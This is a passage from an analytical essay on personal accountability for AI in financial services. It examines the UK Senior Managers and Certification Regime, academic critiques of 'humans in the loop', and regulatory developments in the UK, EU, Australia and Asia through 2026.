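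The SMCR is consistent with the conclusion. It requires reasonable steps, and according to Skillcast, a compliance training company, the FCA must prove that a manager did not take them. Before the regime began, the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, pursued John Pottage, a former head of wealth management at UBS, over compliance failings. A tribunal decided that he had acted reasonably and found in his favour. Francis, in *Gone to Pottage*, treated the decision as a serious setback for attempts to hold senior people at large firms responsible. The case did not involve AI, but a manager with many due diligence reports on file could make a similar argument.

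A manager can therefore no longer excuse a failure by saying that nobody could have understood the system, because the bank should not have used such a system. A manager can still say that they checked it properly and it failed in a way that no check would have found. Yet harm that people fail to foresee is central to the black box problem as Buckley et al. define it. Their proposal makes such harm rarer, but it doesn't make somebody personally liable in every case. Strict liability would, but it would also make the deterrence problem much worse.

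A good deal therefore depends on what counts as reasonable. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, examines the same question in the law of negligence, under which victims sue for compensation. Courts there sometimes use a formula:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, skipping a £20,000 test is negligent if it would have prevented a 10% chance of a £1 million loss, because the expected loss is £100,000. Htin argues that nobody can say what precautions would be adequate for opaque AI or what they would cost, so courts tend to reason backwards from the accident. He proposes replacing the vague standard with processes that a court can verify.

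Due diligence and explainability requirements could do the same for financial managers, which may be the best argument for them. If a regulator required a test for indirect discrimination before a bank used any credit model, a manager who skipped the test would have no defence, and one who ran it would know they had met the requirement. The danger is that firms learn to produce the paperwork without understanding their models.

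### Which criticisms reach a manager?

Much of the scholarly criticism of humans in the loop is about people who review single decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term this narrowly because lawmakers usually do, but they argue that the definition is misleading because it leaves out the people who design a system, choose its data and decide to use it. Their argument supports Buckley and colleagues, because the manager they would hold responsible is one of those people.

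Crootof and colleagues also distinguish nine roles that a human might play, including correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the system down and being accountable for it. The roles need different people. In Michigan, an automated system that accused people of benefit fraud was wrong in 93% of the cases it handled alone and in 44% of those that a person reviewed. The reviewers corrected many errors, but these figures don't show who should be accountable for the rest. The article's human in the loop would be accountable for a bank's refusals, but that would not correct them, so the bank would still need reviewers.

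Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort the reviewers themselves by how much they can do. They treat the human as an "oracle", a term from computing theory for an outside source that a program can consult:

- In trivial monitoring, a loan officer can only let the program finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the program consults the officer once, and the officer's answer is the decision.
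- In involved interaction, the program keeps coming back with questions, such as whether a regular weekly gap in phone use should count.

The last of these might well have exposed the flaw in the phone model. It also leads to a trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues consider unavoidable. More frequent exchanges between human and machine make it easier to see what went into a decision but harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. This affects a responsible manager less than a loan officer, because the statement of responsibilities names the manager in advance, regardless of how the decision was made. But the trade-off still matters when the regulator asks what went wrong and whether the manager should have prevented it.

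Other weaknesses mainly affect reviewers. People who watch a machine for hours get tired, come to trust it out of habit and may have too little time to react. Chiodo and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver got a warning only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A manager deciding whether to buy a credit model can also trust the machine too readily, but has weeks to ask for a second opinion.

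A senior manager who is held personally responsible for an AI system can become a scapegoat. Crootof and colleagues use M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the people behind it. In one of their cases, the captain of the warship USS John McCain put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards. Ten sailors died in the collision that followed. The US Navy charged him with homicide, while nobody who developed or introduced the system faced any known consequences. Like a manager under the SMCR, he was senior and had formal authority, but he lacked the information to use it well.

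Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a human responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A head of lending will usually have the power and the time, but may lack information that a supplier prefers not to share. Under the SMCR, a manager can be blamed for failing to prevent a breach only if the firm has committed one, so in such cases the bank does not clear itself by blaming the manager. A manager can still be penalised alone for breaking a conduct rule, and the regime does not protect against a supplier who shifts the blame. Htin would put duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems, and would presume a developer negligent after unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard. Under the article's proposal, a bank controls its supplier mainly through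 the contract, so the head of lending would need to demand an explanation of the phone score before signing it.

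## How has the article been received, and have regulators taken its path?

Few writers seem to have discussed the proposal in detail. The main exception is Matthias Paul, in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, a chapter of a 2022 Cambridge handbook on responsible AI. Paul cites the working paper, not the article, so he objects to some requirements that the authors later relaxed. He draws on the paper for background on where finance uses AI, disputes the risks it lists and assesses its proposal. He also finds it misleading that the paper groups robo-advisers, which give automated investment advice, with trading systems, because the main job of a robo-adviser is to replace the person who talks to the client.

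### Are the risks new?

Paul agrees that AI in finance involves data, cybersecurity, stability and ethical risks, but he doubts that AI created them. One study he cites found significant bias against immigrant and older loan applicants in lending decisions made without AI. Investors sold in herds and criminals stole passwords long before banks used machine learning. His ethical examples are traders who rigged Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and staff at German banks who had an abbreviation for "old and stupid" customers who would buy unsuitable products. He thinks AI might reduce some of these risks by correcting faulty data or spotting attacks.

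He makes an exception for high-speed trading. Some firms used algorithms to work out what long-term investors were about to buy, bought it first and sold it to them milliseconds later at a higher price. Such front-running is an old abuse, but technology made it more sophisticated and harder to control.

Paul is right about the history, but it weakens the proposal less than he suggests. Buckley and colleagues want a responsible manager because fault is hard to prove when nobody understands a system, and it can be as hard to prove with an old risk as with a new one. An investigator could question the German adviser about a bad sale, but if software recommended the same product, there might be nobody who could explain why.

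Paul is less convincing on suppliers. He thinks the fear of depending on them is overstated, at least in critical areas such as trading, because leading users of AI build their own systems and firms often use several providers at once. His examples include hedge funds and specialist trading firms, which are unlike most banks and insurers. The later British figures on the use of outside suppliers' AI in firms' most important systems suggest that the authors were right to worry.

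### Would the three tools work?

Paul considers the tools important and points out that financial firms already audit their technology suppliers, but he objects to how the authors define the tools. The working paper calls for a full stocktake of an AI's characteristics, including a map of its data. A self-learning system may find new data after its launch, so the map may never be complete. Paul asks whether a firm should then hold back the system, or whether knowing about the gaps is enough. The answer matters to a manager whose defence depends on having done the check properly.

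Paul also thinks that few systems could meet the working paper's standard, which required an explanation detailed enough to rebuild the code. Banks run old programs with millions of lines of code, and many would fail this standard even though they contain no AI. Paul would accept an account of what a system does, its limits and its risks, though he worries that this may be too little for the most dangerous systems. The article ties the level of detail to risk and impact, which largely answers both points.

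His example of the off switch is also useful. A card company can turn off a fraud detection model that criminals have manipulated and still process payments. But a firm that turns off a trading system may lose orders that are partly filled, so its manager needs a plan for what happens next.

Paul would regulate AI more like electricity, with common standards for uses that many industries share, such as face recognition, and special rules for uses that carry new or higher risks. He prefers the EU's draft AI Act, which sorted systems by their purpose and possible harm, to a general responsibility regime. But the Act sets the controls a system needs, while a responsibility regime determines who is accountable if those controls fail. The requirements of a responsibility regime also vary by system, because the reasonable steps for a chatbot differ from those for a credit model.

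### The two chapters of 2023

The authors restated their argument twice in 2023. In April, they and Lucien van Romburg suggested in a chapter, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance and other Regulated Industries* (Arner, Buckley and colleagues, 2023), that their framework could address black box problems in any regulated industry. The extension is plausible where a regulator already licenses firms and can identify the person in charge. European aviation rules, for example, require an airline to appoint an accountable manager. Elsewhere, lawmakers would first have to create such a regime, whereas the original proposal was attractive largely because finance already had several.

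The November chapter, which Buckley and colleagues wrote without Tang, keeps to finance and to the article's definition of the black box problem. The April chapter instead defines the problem as harm from processes that humans neither know about nor control, and for which only the AI is responsible. This definition suits the proposal less well, because holding only the AI responsible is the defence that the authors want to remove.

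### Rules outside the UK

Since March 2021, several jurisdictions have made senior people more clearly responsible for technology. This does not show that the article influenced them, because personal responsibility regimes are older than the article and regulators could have arrived at the same reasons for extending them on their own.

Australia has gone furthest in widening its regime. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced the earlier rules for banks in March 2024 and has covered insurers and the trustees of pension funds since March 2025. Each firm must make someone responsible for information technology, which covers AI without a separate rule. A person who breaches the regime's duties can lose deferred pay and be disqualified, but the law sets no fine for the breach itself. Making someone responsible for technology does not guarantee that they will pay attention to AI. In October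 2024, Australia's securities regulator reported on 23 financial firms and found that nearly half had no AI policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, although the regime did not yet cover all 23.

The EU has kept to collective responsibility. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives a firm's management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date. National authorities can still penalise individual members where national law makes them responsible. The act also gives European supervisors direct oversight of critical technology suppliers, and in November 2025 they named 19 of them. Buckley and colleagues doubted this kind of external governance, but it addresses firms' shared dependence on suppliers, which their proposal does not resolve.

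The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, is closer to the approach that Paul preferred. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, or if they set prices for life and health insurance. A bank that uses such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They monitor the system and can override it, so they are humans in the loop in the more common sense. The act does not make them personally answerable for the system in the way the SMCR does for a senior manager. It gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The rejected applicant in the phone example would therefore have a right to an explanation, which the article's firm recommendation does not guarantee.

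Buckley and colleagues had welcomed a measure on senior managers in IOSCO's consultation, and IOSCO kept it, with the same limits, in its final guidance of September 2021.

In Asia, regulators have mostly added AI to the existing duties of boards and senior managers. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks that their boards and senior management remain accountable for all decisions driven by generative AI, and told them to keep a human in the loop in the early stages of customer-facing uses. Hong Kong's securities regulator issued a circular on AI language models that November, and the first of its four principles covers senior management's responsibilities. A year later, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk under the oversight of boards and senior managers. Firms with material exposure to AI would set up a committee drawn from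 several functions. This committee would resemble the article's review committee, but its members would come from inside the firm and would oversee AI risk as well as advise on it.

### The British debate of 2026

The UK is the fullest test of the proposal, because its regulators have relied on the SMCR instead of writing rules for AI. Jessica Rusu of the FCA said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). It would also apply the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

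The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, have declined to create a separate senior manager post for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that they defended this position before Parliament's Treasury Committee. The law firm expects attention at many companies to fall on the head of operations, who is normally in charge of technology. This is similar to the single technology post that Buckley and colleagues recommend, and it has the same weakness. The head of operations may know whether a credit model runs reliably but not whether phone habits are a fair basis for lending.

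MPs on that committee wanted the regulators to be clearer. In the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, they criticised a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. As the law firm Linklaters summarises the recommendations, the MPs wanted three things:

- By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish practical guidance on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI.
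- The FCA and the Bank of England should run stress tests designed for AI.
- The Treasury should bring major AI and cloud suppliers under the UK's regime for critical third parties.

Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that legal experts supported the call for guidance and wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures under the existing rules. The industry was less keen. According to Linklaters, firms would have to treat new guidance as if it were binding, although it would overlap with the Consumer Duty and the SMCR. This is a fair concern about paperwork, but vague duties are also a problem, because a manager who cannot tell what counts as a reasonable step may do too little or avoid a useful system altogether.

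In April the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank rejected the committee's "wait and see" description. They replied that existing frameworks already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). Their reply answers the charge that AI is unregulated, but not the request to explain what the regulation requires of a manager.

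The clearest official support for the article's distinction came in May. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. Their position was close to that of Buckley et al., who use "human in the loop" to mean accountability, although the executives' wording sounds like a rejection of the article's subtitle. The remarks did not change any rules.

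The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, reached a similar position on the existing rules. It was published in July 2026 (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*), and its seven recommendations do not include a separate rulebook for AI. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA will also review which activities it regulates.

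Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* raises the question of what happens when the human in the loop disappears. The legal answer is fairly simple for the human in the article, because a manager can remain responsible for an agent even if nobody watches each transaction, but the practical answer is harder. If an agent moves money faster than anyone can check, the manager has to take reasonable steps beforehand, such as limiting what it may spend, testing it before launch and setting up alarms that stop it.

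### Has the guidance made managers' duties clear?

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, covering governance and accountability, the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, and firms' ability to withstand disruption. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that firms wanted the examples because they struggled to apply existing rules to new situations, though they had welcomed the FCA's decision not to write special rules for AI. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

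David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, and described a gap in senior managers' accountability. Examples can help a manager recognise an obvious failure, but they are less useful in a borderline case, such as a model that passed every test and later discriminated in a way that none of the tests covered. The article is also vague about such cases, so the British experience does not yet supply the standard the article lacks.

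The FCA was more direct about responsibility in its statement on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The statement, published on 24 November, set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A bank therefore cannot pass responsibility to the agent, which is the article's central claim stated almost as simply as possible.

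The statement also covers companies that may not yet be under financial regulation. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, explains that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others may come to need it as they develop. The SMCR assigns responsibility inside authorised firms, so it offers little help if an unauthorised technology company sells an agent directly to consumers. Regulators would have to bring that company under regulation, which Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes as a possibility, before they could rely on its internal governance under the SMCR.

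The FCA has proposed to relax one part of the regime by letting firms notify it of appointments to some senior roles instead of seeking approval beforehand. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about unsuitable appointments. Managers could still be held liable after a failure, but the FCA would lose a chance to ask, before the appointment, whether someone in charge of AI knows enough about it.

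### Do named managers understand their AI?

The Bank of England and FCA survey of 2024 found that 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, and 72% said that executive leadership was accountable for uses of AI. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. A regulator may then face a dispute over who was in charge, which a personal responsibility regime should prevent.

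Understanding lagged behind, with only 34% of firms saying they completely understood the AI they used and 46% saying they understood it partly, often because an outside supplier had built it. Firms rated themselves and may have meant different things by "complete". The survey also cannot show whether understanding would have been worse without the SMCR. Still, the figures suggest that naming a responsible person is not enough to make a firm understand its systems, which supports the article's decision to add due diligence and explainability to the basic duty.

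Enforcement may become more common. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action after the FCA found failings at more than 200 companies. A 2023 penalty is the best guide to how a case against a manager might go, though it concerned an IT migration rather than AI.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by an IT company in its parent group. The platform failed at once, many customers could not use their accounts properly, and normal service did not return until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised its supplier properly, and had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready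 without checking them well enough.

The case closely matches how Buckley and colleagues want due diligence to work. The PRA only had to show that Abarca should have asked for better evidence. A bank manager who accepts an AI developer's word that a model is fair could face a similar charge, and the regulator would not need to explain how the model works to prove it.

The fine is weaker as a deterrent. It came five years after the failure and was cut by 30% because Abarca settled. At the 5% odds in the earlier invented example, a fine of that size has an expected cost of about £4,100. Damage to a manager's reputation and career may well be a far greater loss, but a regulator that wants managers to turn down profitable AI cannot rely on fines of this size.
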